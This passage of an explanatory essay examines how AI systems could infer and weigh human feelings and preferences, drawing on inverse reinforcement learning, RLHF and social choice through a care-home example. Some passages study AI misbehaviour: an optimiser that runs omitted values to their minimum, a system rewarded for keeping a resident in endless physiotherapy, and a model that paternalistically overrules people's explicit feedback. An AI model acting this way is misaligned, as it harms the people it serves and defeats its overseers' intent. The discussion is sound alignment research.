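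More ambiguity appears when one choice leads to another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour alone can't reveal a bonus for reaching a situation if leaving takes the same amount away. Suppose Ana walks to the garden each morning and sits there. Perhaps the walk is worth 0 to her, sitting 3 and turning back at the gate 0, or the walk is worth 3, sitting 0 and turning back −3. Either way she gets 3 in total if she walks and sits, and 0 if she turns back or stays indoors, so she behaves the same. But when builders close the garden and the path leads only to a corridor, she will stay indoors if she enjoys the sitting and still go if she enjoys the walk.

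The standard models for inferring rewards from behaviour include a *discount factor*, which sets how much less a pleasure counts for each step of delay. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the observer gets this factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the real one. Hidden bonuses like the one for reaching the garden can be arbitrarily large, so a tiny error multiplied by a huge bonus can outweigh everything else. This is a worst case and may be far from typical.

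The method can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. People mostly take routes that suit them, so the assumption was close to the truth. The recommendations were also for the same kind of journey as the data.

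Inferring what people like from their choices is harder when they are still finding out themselves. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. They model a learner whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify the best option well enough by assuming it is the learner's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how good the other options are. If Ana tries porridge and toast and then settles on eggs, an observer may not be able to tell which of the other two to give her when the eggs run out.

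People may also misjudge how well their choices turn out. Suppose a heat pad eases Ana's back on 40% of mornings, but she counts half of its failures as successes. She will think it works on 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of mornings. If she misjudges her other remedies in the same way, she will behave exactly like someone who judges accurately and whose remedies are as good as Ana thinks hers are. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that nobody can tell two such people apart by watching what they do.

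Intervening sometimes helps. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an accurate person gives up on it, while someone with strong confirmation bias, who discounts whatever contradicts her expectations, carries on. But the observer would learn nothing from this test about a person whose only error is to overlook successes. Making a heat pad fail would also put Ana through several painful mornings.

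*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how goals lead to behaviour from cases where the goal is already known. The observer must then assume that Ana resembles the people in those cases. To infer feelings this way, someone must also have used another method to find out what those people felt.

### Wanting, liking and remembering

Someone could correctly infer what Ana prefers and still be wrong about what she enjoys. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences but not the human reward that helped produce them. Brain research supports this distinction.

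The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he reports that "liking" depends on small, fragile brain circuits, and "wanting" on a much larger system that uses the chemical dopamine. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes some of the evidence. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. But changing dopamine doesn't reliably change "liking" reactions, such as licking the lips at a sweet taste. (Lip-licking is behaviour too, so even here researchers have to assume that it goes with pleasure.)

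"Wanting" in this sense is an urge that cues can trigger. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which has a definite aim, as when Ana wants to stop eating cake. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that "wanting" and "liking" generally go together, so people's choices are normally a fair guide to what gives them pleasure. Addiction is the best-known exception, since the urge for a drug can remain extremely strong long after the drug stops giving pleasure. Food can have a milder effect of the same kind. According to *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, cues can lead people to eat more tasty food without a matching rise in enjoyment. So the sight of the trolley might make Ana take the cake even if she enjoys it no more than fruit.

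Memory is another source of error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished *experienced utility*, how good or bad someone feels from moment to moment, from *remembered utility*, how good or bad the episode seems afterwards. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues used cold water to make the two conflict.

Thirty-two male students each did two trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. During both trials, they rated their discomfort on a meter from 0 to 14. Within half an hour, expecting a third trial, they chose which of the two to repeat.

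The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Kahneman and colleagues had found in earlier studies that people judge an episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last, which explains the choice. Average discomfort on the meter at 60 seconds was almost the same in the short and long trials, at 8.4 and 8.3, but it fell by about 2.7 during the long trial's extra half-minute. The averaging rule therefore gives 8.4 for the short trial and about (8.3 + 5.6) ÷ 2, or 7.0, for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly.

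Most of the students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. This counts against defending their choice as a sensible preference for a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel. A system that assumed the students were rationally avoiding pain would infer from their choices that the long trial hurt less.

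Observers can make the same mistake. Among colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, length made no significant difference to how bad patients later judged the procedure to be, or to how bad the doctors and nurses judged it. A system trained on such ratings could learn to add a mildly painful ending without anyone intending it. Some people have considered doing this on purpose, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* analyses the ethics.

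The pattern has limits. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that average discomfort during a demanding mental task affected how people remembered it, as did the worst and last moments. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which people judging an ordinary day largely ignored how it ended, and the average of their feelings through the day best predicted their judgement. So Ana may answer "How was your day?" more accurately than "How was your injection?"

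### Can people be wrong about what they feel now?

The meter readings came from the students themselves, so the experiment relies on people knowing how much something hurts while it is hurting. Many philosophers have thought that people can't be wrong about this, because how a feeling seems and how it is don't appear to differ. If Ana's back seems to her to hurt, then it hurts, whereas a straight stick can look bent when it is half under water.

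The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, replies that "appears" has two meanings. "It appears to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat" expresses a judgement. "The top line appears longer", said by someone who knows that it is an illusion, describes an experience. An experience is trivially the way it is, but a person's judgement about it can still be mistaken. Some judgements, such as "I am thinking", guarantee their own truth. But saying "I am speaking" aloud also guarantees its own truth and requires no introspection, while judging "I am not angry" doesn't make it true.

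He has got that last claim wrong. When his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again, he sincerely considers whether he is, finds no anger and says so. But he thinks he is usually mistaken in these situations, because his wife is better at reading his face than he is at introspecting.

He also argues that people misjudge their own visual experience. Most say that they see a wide area of a desk clearly all at once. If they stare straight ahead and bring in a playing card from the side at arm's length, they are surprised by how near the centre it must be before they can read it. This shows only that their eyesight is worse than they thought, but most of those who then paid attention to what they saw outside the point they were looking at decided that they had been wrong about the experience too. Experts also disagree. At a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind,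 after a week on the topic, 17 participants thought that thinking has a distinctive feel and 8 thought that it doesn't.

Most of these examples concern the structure of experience, but the care home needs to know simpler things, such as whether Ana's back hurts more than it did yesterday. Schwitzgebel admits it is hard to go badly wrong about vivid pain, but he thinks milder cases are less clear, since people confuse slight pains with itches, and a footballer may sincerely deny that he is hurt. The story about the dishes is more troubling for anyone who collects ratings, because anger is an ordinary emotion. A defender of introspection could say Schwitzgebel's anger was unconscious, so he was right about what he *felt*. Schwitzgebel doubts this is true every time, but it is hard to see how anyone could check.

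### Learning from ratings

Suppose people can't be wrong about their present feelings. Then the errors in a sincere, immediate rating come from putting the feeling into a number, as when Ana hesitates between 6 and 7. Like the random errors in Ben's ratings of a photograph, these errors mostly cancel out over many ratings. The best way to train a system would then be to ask people often how they feel at that moment.

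If Schwitzgebel is right, averaging won't remove some errors in people's reports of their feelings. Suppose Ben's irritation at bath time is usually about 4 out of 10, but he thinks of himself as easy-going and reports 1. A hundred of his ratings will average 1. A system that read his face and correctly predicted 4 would miss his rating by 3 points every time, and training it on his ratings would push its prediction down to 1.

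Schwitzgebel points out that introspection can also fail by giving no answer. If a form requires a number, a resident who can't tell whether she is sad or just tired will still write one down, and the system will learn from it as if she had known.

Developers could let the system discount ratings that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this by dropping the usual assumption that everyone's judgements are equally consistent, and reports better results even when it detects bias imperfectly. But it warns of paternalism if a language model is allowed to "determine truth despite explicit feedback". Such a model could wrongly overrule Ben, who may be as calm as he says even though his face looks cross.

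### Hidden causes in people and elsewhere

Much of this difficulty has nothing to do with feelings. A system trying to help a company by studying its decisions would have the same trouble telling what the company was aiming at from what it was bad at, although companies have no feelings. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever also has to assume something about how infections behave, because a fever can have other causes.

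*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, points to a difference between inferring preferences and choosing between physical theories. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one an engineer uses. The hypotheses that someone is a cake-lover or a contrarian also make the same predictions, but they call for opposite menus. This difference is a possible reply to the objection that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, since scientists constantly choose between hidden causes that fit the same data.

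People face this problem with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A nurse can assume that Ana's likes and dislikes work much like her own. A language model can learn the results of such assumptions from explanations in its training text, such as "she took the cake to be polite" or "he said he was fine, but he wasn't". The model's developers then have to assume that these explanations are mostly right. Anyone who learns about people from what others say has to make the same assumption.

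Feelings are unusual in that nobody can check the answer independently. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a patient's blood, and the result can show that both the doctor and the patient were wrong. No test, not even a brain scan, can do that for Ana's enjoyment of cake. The staff can compare what she takes, how much she leaves, how she looks while eating, and what she says then and the next day. Habit can distort her choices and politeness can distort her words, but they are unlikely to distort all the evidence in the same direction. If it all suggests that she prefers cake, only a far-fetched explanation could make fruit her real preference. But if she always takes the cake, looks bored eating it and says it was lovely, both a nurse and a machine would have to guess whether she enjoys it.

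## Once feelings are known, how much do they count?

Suppose the staff know how much Ana enjoys cake and how much she hates six o'clock, and the planning system has this information too. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh her hatred of six o'clock against falls and pounds. If the managers leave it out of the objective, the system will give it no weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens in general when a designer leaves something out of an AI's objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise its score.

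Their first result is that if the robot ever settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. That would raise its score, so it couldn't have settled yet. The proof doesn't depend on what the robot knows, so a robot that could measure the missing attribute perfectly would still run it down.

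Running an attribute down isn't always a disaster, since the gains elsewhere may be worth it. The second result gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges.) This condition tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it there already is. When it holds, however bad an outcome we name, the robot will end up somewhere worse if the missing attribute can fall far enough.

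Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two into the objective because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

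### Speed and calm

Putting a feeling into the objective doesn't help much if its weight is far too small. Suppose the carers have ten units of effort to divide between speed and calm on the morning round. Speed gets residents to breakfast promptly, while calm includes things like sitting with Ana for a few minutes before helping her up. Let the true value of the morning be √*s* + √*c*, where *s* and *c* are the units spent on speed and calm. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either does less good than the one before.

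The system maximises √*s* + *w*√*c*, where *w* is the weight the managers gave to calm. It shifts effort between *s* and *c* until a little more effort on either would raise the score by the same amount, which happens when *c* = *w*²*s*.

| Weight on calm (*w*) | Units of speed | Units of calm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the proper weight) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
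| 0 (calm left out) | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Halving the weight lowers the value by only 5%. Cutting it to a tenth lowers the value by 23%, close to the 29% that the managers lose by leaving calm out altogether. The formula squares the weight, so at a tenth of its proper weight calm gets a hundredth of the effort that speed gets. In every row of the table, the system may have full information about calm. Too much weight does just as much harm. If *w* is 10, the value is again 3.46, because breakfast is hours late even though everyone is perfectly calm.

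The loss here is limited because calm can't fall below zero. A loss can be unlimited only if the neglected thing can keep getting worse, as a resident's fear of the carers perhaps can.

A small error in the objective sometimes does much more damage than in this example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give some credit for a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose a system scores 20 points when a resident recovers from a fall and, by mistake, 1 point for each day of physiotherapy. Over a hundred days, physiotherapy that never ends earns 100 points, while recovery after ten days earns only 30, so the system scores higher by keeping the resident in treatment.

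Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot can hold everything the objective doesn't mention at its present level, though that is hard for things nobody has listed. Alternatively, the designers can keep changing the objective. If the care home starts with eight units of speed and two of calm, a little more calm is worth twice as much as the same amount of speed. The managers could tell the system to increase only calm, and stop it when calm reaches five. If they forget to stop it, all ten units go to calm and the value drops to 3.16. This second remedy therefore works only if people can react quickly relative to how fast the system changes things, and if the system wastes nothing when it moves units from one attribute to another.

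### Why numbers get more weight

People decide what goes into an objective, and they tend to give more weight to whatever is presented as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between a $100 hotel with three stars and a $400 hotel with five. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and 51.6% of them chose the expensive hotel. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and 33.0% chose it.

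A second experiment, with 2,000 people, is more informative because it had a baseline. Participants decided which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the company and the other more likely to stay. The share who chose the engineer more likely to advance was 27.9% when both likelihoods were given as numbers and 32.7% when both were given in words. It rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was a number. The instructions gave an exact translation, such as "Almost certain = 95%", so the words held the same information as the numbers.

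The bias can cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired someone to answer trivia questions and earned a bonus for each correct answer their hire gave. They saw each candidate's scores on two other games, one as a number and one as a bar. Participants earned 6% less when the score shown as a number was the worse predictor of trivia performance.

Chang and colleagues think numbers have this effect because they are easy to compare. They tested whether people take a number as a sign that something is important, and found no evidence of it. The effect isn't specific to feelings, because the researchers chose at random which attribute to present as a number. Managers who saw residents' distress in figures and falls only in words would presumably favour their sleep. But in practice managers usually get a number for falls and not for distress. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's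 Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer who is deciding whether to have treatment. Doctors can easily put a figure on the months she might gain, but not on what those months would be like.

### What Twitter counted

People notice the attribute described to them in words, and some still base their choice on it, whereas an attribute left out of an optimiser's objective has no effect on the score.

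Social media companies face this problem on a very large scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that they broadly aim to keep people entertained, but that this aim is too vague to determine which post a particular person should see next. So they rank posts by something more specific, usually the chance that the person will reply, share or linger.

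Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. They rated the feelings each tweet expressed and the feelings it gave them, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

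The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). Political tweets expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also slightly more happiness. Overall, they wanted the selected tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted the selected political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than without it.

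Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, and made people happier. The exercise is only a rough guide to what a company could do with millions of tweets, because it had about twenty per person to choose from and half of those had already been selected for engagement.

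Companies take some account of people's wishes. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms survey users about individual posts, predict the answers and use the predictions in their rankings. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because survey answers are scarce compared with clicks. So the fault is closer to the third row of the speed-and-calm table than to the fourth.

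A newer audit suggests how much a single weight can matter. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.302). But among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote values that went against the person's own (−0.150), more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

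Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. People like and share posts that fit their values, but they often reply in order to object, and X's formula can give a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose Ben has a 25% chance of liking a picture of a garden and no chance of replying to it. He has a 5% chance of liking an infuriating remark about pensions and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the garden scores 0.25 and the remark scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32, so Ben sees the remark. The explanation is tentative because the study didn't test it causally and only 149 participants supplied usable data on their own engagement.

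### Training on what a program can check

Developers of language models have a similar reason to favour what they can count. They now do much of their training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions and code that has to pass tests. The program can mark millions of attempts at almost no cost. No program can check whether a letter of condolence consoled anyone. Developers can ask people instead, but people are slow. They can also use a reward model, but on the writing benchmark many reward models were hardly better than chance at picking the story that readers preferred.

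Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Training on checkable tasks is a likely cause of this gap, though they don't say so. Open-ended tasks are also longer and messier, which may contribute to it.

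Being hard to verify is different from depending on feelings, however. Open-ended research is hard to verify but has little to do with feelings, and it is easy to verify whether Ana gave a letter 8 out of 10. The obstacle is that she has to read every letter. Felt qualities can therefore get too little weight in training because feedback about them takes more work to collect, even if nobody thinks they matter less.

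### Comparing Ana's distress with Ben's

If cost and convenience are a poor basis for the weights, the managers might try to base them on the facts instead. If Ana's distress at six o'clock is twice as strong as Ben's, it should presumably count twice as much, but someone first has to compare the two.

Economists use *utility* to mean how much an outcome is worth to a person. They usually estimate it from choices, but choices don't determine the unit. Suppose a late breakfast is worth 10 to Ana and an early one 0, while for Ben a late one is worth 0 and an early one 6. Adding these up favours late breakfast by 10 to 6. If we double all of Ben's numbers, they still predict every choice he makes, because their proportions stay the same, but the total now favours early breakfast by 12 to 10.

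*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of pooling preferences of this kind amount to adding up people's utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. If the unit is the distance between a person's worst and best option, Ana and Ben each count for 1 and the result is a tie. If the unit is a pound the person would pay, the richer of the two will often get their way. Using either method sets how much Ana counts relative to Ben, even if the system's designers thought they were only cleaning the data.

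The British economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case for doubting that science can supply the unit. His *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), first published in 1938, treats comparisons between people's satisfactions as closer to judgements of value than of fact. An article in Mises Wire, an online magazine of free-market economics, points out that he didn't call them meaningless, though people often think he did. He was happy to assume for practical purposes that people are equally capable of satisfaction, but he held that this assumption comes from ethics. He thought his dispute with other economists made very little practical difference.

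*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* takes a stricter position. It argues that "equal" means nothing without a unit and that satisfaction has no unit, so we can't assume, even on ethical grounds, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. But Drakopoulos (1989) observes in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that economists often reject such comparisons in theory while accepting policies that seem to need them, such as higher tax rates for the rich.

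The strict position is also hard to reconcile with a nurse's ordinary work. If she can know that Ana is in agony and that Ben has a slight itch, she can know that Ana's pain is worse. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, likewise makes a commonsense case for comparing people's utilities. Feelings seem to have a strength of their own, and faces, words and shared biology are evidence of it, even if choices alone do not reveal the unit. The evidence is much weaker for close comparisons, such as whether Ana minds six o'clock twice as much as Ben or one and a half times as much.

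### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the most influential argument for adding utilities up. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises its assumptions. Each person's preferences among risky options must be consistent in the way that expected-utility theory requires, and so must society's. If everyone is indifferent between two options, society must be indifferent as well. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For two people, this is:

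society's utility = *a* × (Ana's utility) + *b* × (Ben's utility)

The theorem gives the form of the formula but not the weights *a* and *b*, which reflect comparisons between people. Harsanyi thought that whether these weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information about people is available. He hoped that enough information would reduce the disagreement.

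More information would help with the unit, but it wouldn't settle how much each person's gain should count. Suppose the managers had a perfect meter that measured everyone's well-being on the same scale. A carer has a free half-hour, which would raise Ben's well-being from 20 to 25 or Ana's from 5 to 9. If everyone's gains count equally, Ben gets the half-hour, because he would gain 5 and Ana would gain 4. A manager who accepts these readings but thinks that help should go first to those who are worst off would give it to Ana.

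Harsanyi's defenders can reply that her rule breaks one of his assumptions, but they would have to persuade her that the assumption is more reasonable than her concern for Ana. Critics also object that he derives utilities from choices among gambles. If Ben is cautious and Ana isn't, their utilities may differ because of how they feel about risk, even if their lives are equally good.

### Values without a common unit

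Weighing is also difficult within a single person's mind. Suppose Ana can move to a sunny room over the noisy kitchen or to a dark, quiet one, and finds neither better. The manager then offers a new lamp for the quiet room, which would definitely improve it, but she still can't choose. If she had valued the rooms equally, this small improvement should have settled the choice, so the rooms weren't equal. Philosophers who accept this reasoning call the rooms *incomparable*, and often explain this by saying that sunlight and quiet are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common unit.

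Others think Ana just doesn't know which room she would prefer, which is hard to rule out because she has lived in neither. Either way, a system that forces her to choose will get a false picture of her preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for generally collecting preference data this way, without letting people answer that two things can't be compared. Ana might pick the sunny room on Monday and the quiet one on Tuesday, and the system would wrongly infer that she is careless or irrational.

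*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) analyses this problem in a formal model and finds that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. It also describes a problem that indecision doesn't explain. Some priorities, such as equal treatment, concern the whole pattern of decisions. Whether it is fair to wake Ana at six may depend on whether the staff wake everyone else at that time too, so a manager who sees only Ana's case can't express that view by picking one of two options.

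An optimiser can do some useful work without a common unit. Suppose the home has three timetables, with these monthly results:

| Timetable | Falls | Unwelcome wakings |
|---|---|---|
| Six o'clock for everyone | 3 | 900 |
| Residents sleep in | 4 | 0 |
| Six o'clock on weekdays, with a smaller team | 4 | 650 |

The system can reject the last timetable, because letting residents sleep in causes fewer unwelcome wakings and no additional falls. It can't choose between the other two without a weight, so it should hand that choice to somebody.

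An economist might object that whoever chooses reveals a weight anyway. On the original figures, a manager who lets people sleep in does imply that avoiding an unwelcome waking is worth at least £7.78. But that is only a lower limit, and her decision about night-time noise might imply an upper limit of £3. Someone who believes in incommensurable values would say that the manager creates a weight when she chooses, and that the system had no earlier one to discover.

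### Cruel and mistaken pleasures

Some feelings perhaps shouldn't count at all. Suppose Ben and four friends enjoy mocking a resident with dementia, who never notices. If each of them gains 3 units of pleasure and she loses none, total pleasure rises by 15 units.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that even a spiteful pleasure is good in itself, and that spite is normally wrong because it causes more pain than pleasure. That explanation fails in this case unless the mockery does some other harm, for example by making the carers rougher with her. Harsanyi, though also a utilitarian, later argued for excluding preferences that come from malice or envy. That gives the answer most people want here, but someone has to decide which preferences are malicious.

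This problem came up in the Twitter experiment. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, hostility to the reader's own side fell, but hostility to the other side stayed about the same. They also tried breaking ties between tweets a person wanted equally in favour of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility. The researchers added this rule because they thought hostility was bad, not because readers had asked for it.

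Mistaken pleasures are harder to judge. Suppose a resident is happy all week because she believes her sister, who is dead, will visit on Sunday. By Monday she has forgotten, and is looking forward to the next Sunday. One nurse thinks her happiness is worth as much as anyone's, while another thinks happiness is worth less if it depends on a false belief that the staff keep up. They agree about how she feels and how she would feel if they told her the truth, so studying her feelings further won't settle their disagreement.

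### Six who like the radio and four who can't bear it

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of options instead of setting weights by hand. This method is not neutral, because the training procedure contains its own weighting rule.

Suppose ten residents share a lounge. Six slightly prefer the radio on, which is worth 1 unit to each. The other four wear hearing aids and find the noise miserable, so silence is worth 5 units to each. The total is 20 units for silence and 6 for the radio, which favours silence.

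Now suppose a system is trained only on their choices between the two. The usual method scores each option with the formula that related Ana's choices between cake and fruit to her rewards, with *β* set to 1. They choose the radio in 60% of the comparisons, so training makes its score higher than that of silence by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and the system turns the radio on. This difference reflects how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they feel. If the noise became ten times more painful for the four, the data would not change.

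Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poor American students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which spares most users a little reading but may keep poorer ones from going to college.

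The Borda count also depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the system adds television to the comparisons. The six prefer the radio to silence and silence to television. The four prefer silence to television and television to the radio. The radio wins 60% of its comparisons against each alternative. Silence wins 40% against the radio and 100% against television, for an average of 70%, so the system turns the radio off. Nobody has changed their mind about the radio or silence, and nobody likes television best. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, a Borda rule can pass over an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

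Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that when each person contributes a single comparison, every method loses much of the achievable welfare in some possible population, and that the worst-case loss grows the more reliably people choose what they prefer. This is because when people choose erratically if they hardly care and consistently if they care a lot, the mix of answers contains some information about how strongly they feel. That information disappears if they always choose what they prefer, however slightly.

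Asking people directly how much they care recovers information about intensity, but it gives them an incentive to exaggerate. If a system adds up reported distress, a resident who wants silence does better by reporting 50 than 5. The Borda rule has a similar weakness, because voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The intense minority in the lounge wants relief from pain, but in other cases it might be a small group of fanatics.

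Pooling people's wishes can also lose the conditions attached to them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people often attach conditions, such as wanting a behaviour only if they request it, and that a choice between two answers can't record them. The four residents might be content to have the radio on for the one o'clock news, but a single score for "radio" can't record that.

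### Judgements and reports

"Ana is distressed when staff wake her at six" is a report, while "Her distress matters more than the delay" is a judgement. In Searle's four-cell table, the report belongs in the left-hand column, with epistemically objective claims, and the judgement in the right-hand column, with epistemically subjective ones. Two managers might agree about every feeling in the building and still set *v*, the charge for an unwelcome waking, at £2 and £20. Their disagreement is epistemically subjective, like one about whether Clinton was a good president.

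A system could predict that one manager will say £2 and the other £20, and even what figure they would agree on after a long meeting. These predictions describe the managers' opinions. Anyone who used one as the weight would be deciding that the managers' opinion is the right standard, and the residents might disagree.

A moral realist thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, and so will deny that the disagreement shows there is no right answer. People once disagreed about the age of the Earth, even though it had a definite age all along. On this view there may be a correct value of *v*, or at least a correct range, and one of the managers is wrong. The realist can point to cases where hardly anyone hesitates. Someone who thought that a one-minute delay outweighed an hour of agony would seem to have missed something, not just to have unusual tastes.

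The comparison with the Earth has a weakness, because geologists could settle its age by measuring rocks, and nobody has proposed a measurement that would settle *v*. If the realist is right, the correct weight exists but the managers can't look it up. But if every weight that a reasonable person could defend is above £7.78, the system should let the residents sleep, and the managers needn't agree on a more exact figure. Robbins's remark about slender practical implications is right about decisions like that, but wrong about those where the reasonable weights fall on both sides of the threshold.

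For those, people can try to agree on a procedure instead of a number. Suppose the five members of a committee have to set *v*, and privately think it should be £0, £5, £12, £20 and £100. They could agree in advance to use the middle figure, £12, which lets the residents sleep in. The member who said £100 can't raise the result by saying £1,000. If the committee averaged the figures instead, she would raise it from £27.40 to £207.40. The member who said £0 may still think £12 is absurd, but accept it as people accept the result of an election they have lost. Tasioulas's complaint that optimisers neglect the procedures people use to reach decisions is strongest here.

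The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that procedures have limits too. As *Welfarist Control Design* explains, he considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, without comparing how much different people care. No such rule can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda rule failed the second requirement when television changed the result in the lounge. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the limits change if a rule can use some comparisons between people, but the committee then faces Robbins's objection to such comparisons again. The middle figure escapes Arrow's result because the members are choosing a point on a line and each prefers points nearer her own, but it ignores how strongly they feel.

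A procedure also needs rules about who takes part, and those rules affect the weights. A committee of managers will probably set a lower *v* than a committee of residents, because the residents are the ones who have to get up. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. An advantage of the committee is that its members can see the rule and vote to change it, which the residents in the lounge couldn't do with the Borda count. But a resident with advanced dementia can't vote. Her daughter may have to speak for her, and if the daughter also pays the bills, their interests may conflict.

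## Will a system that knows what people value act on it?

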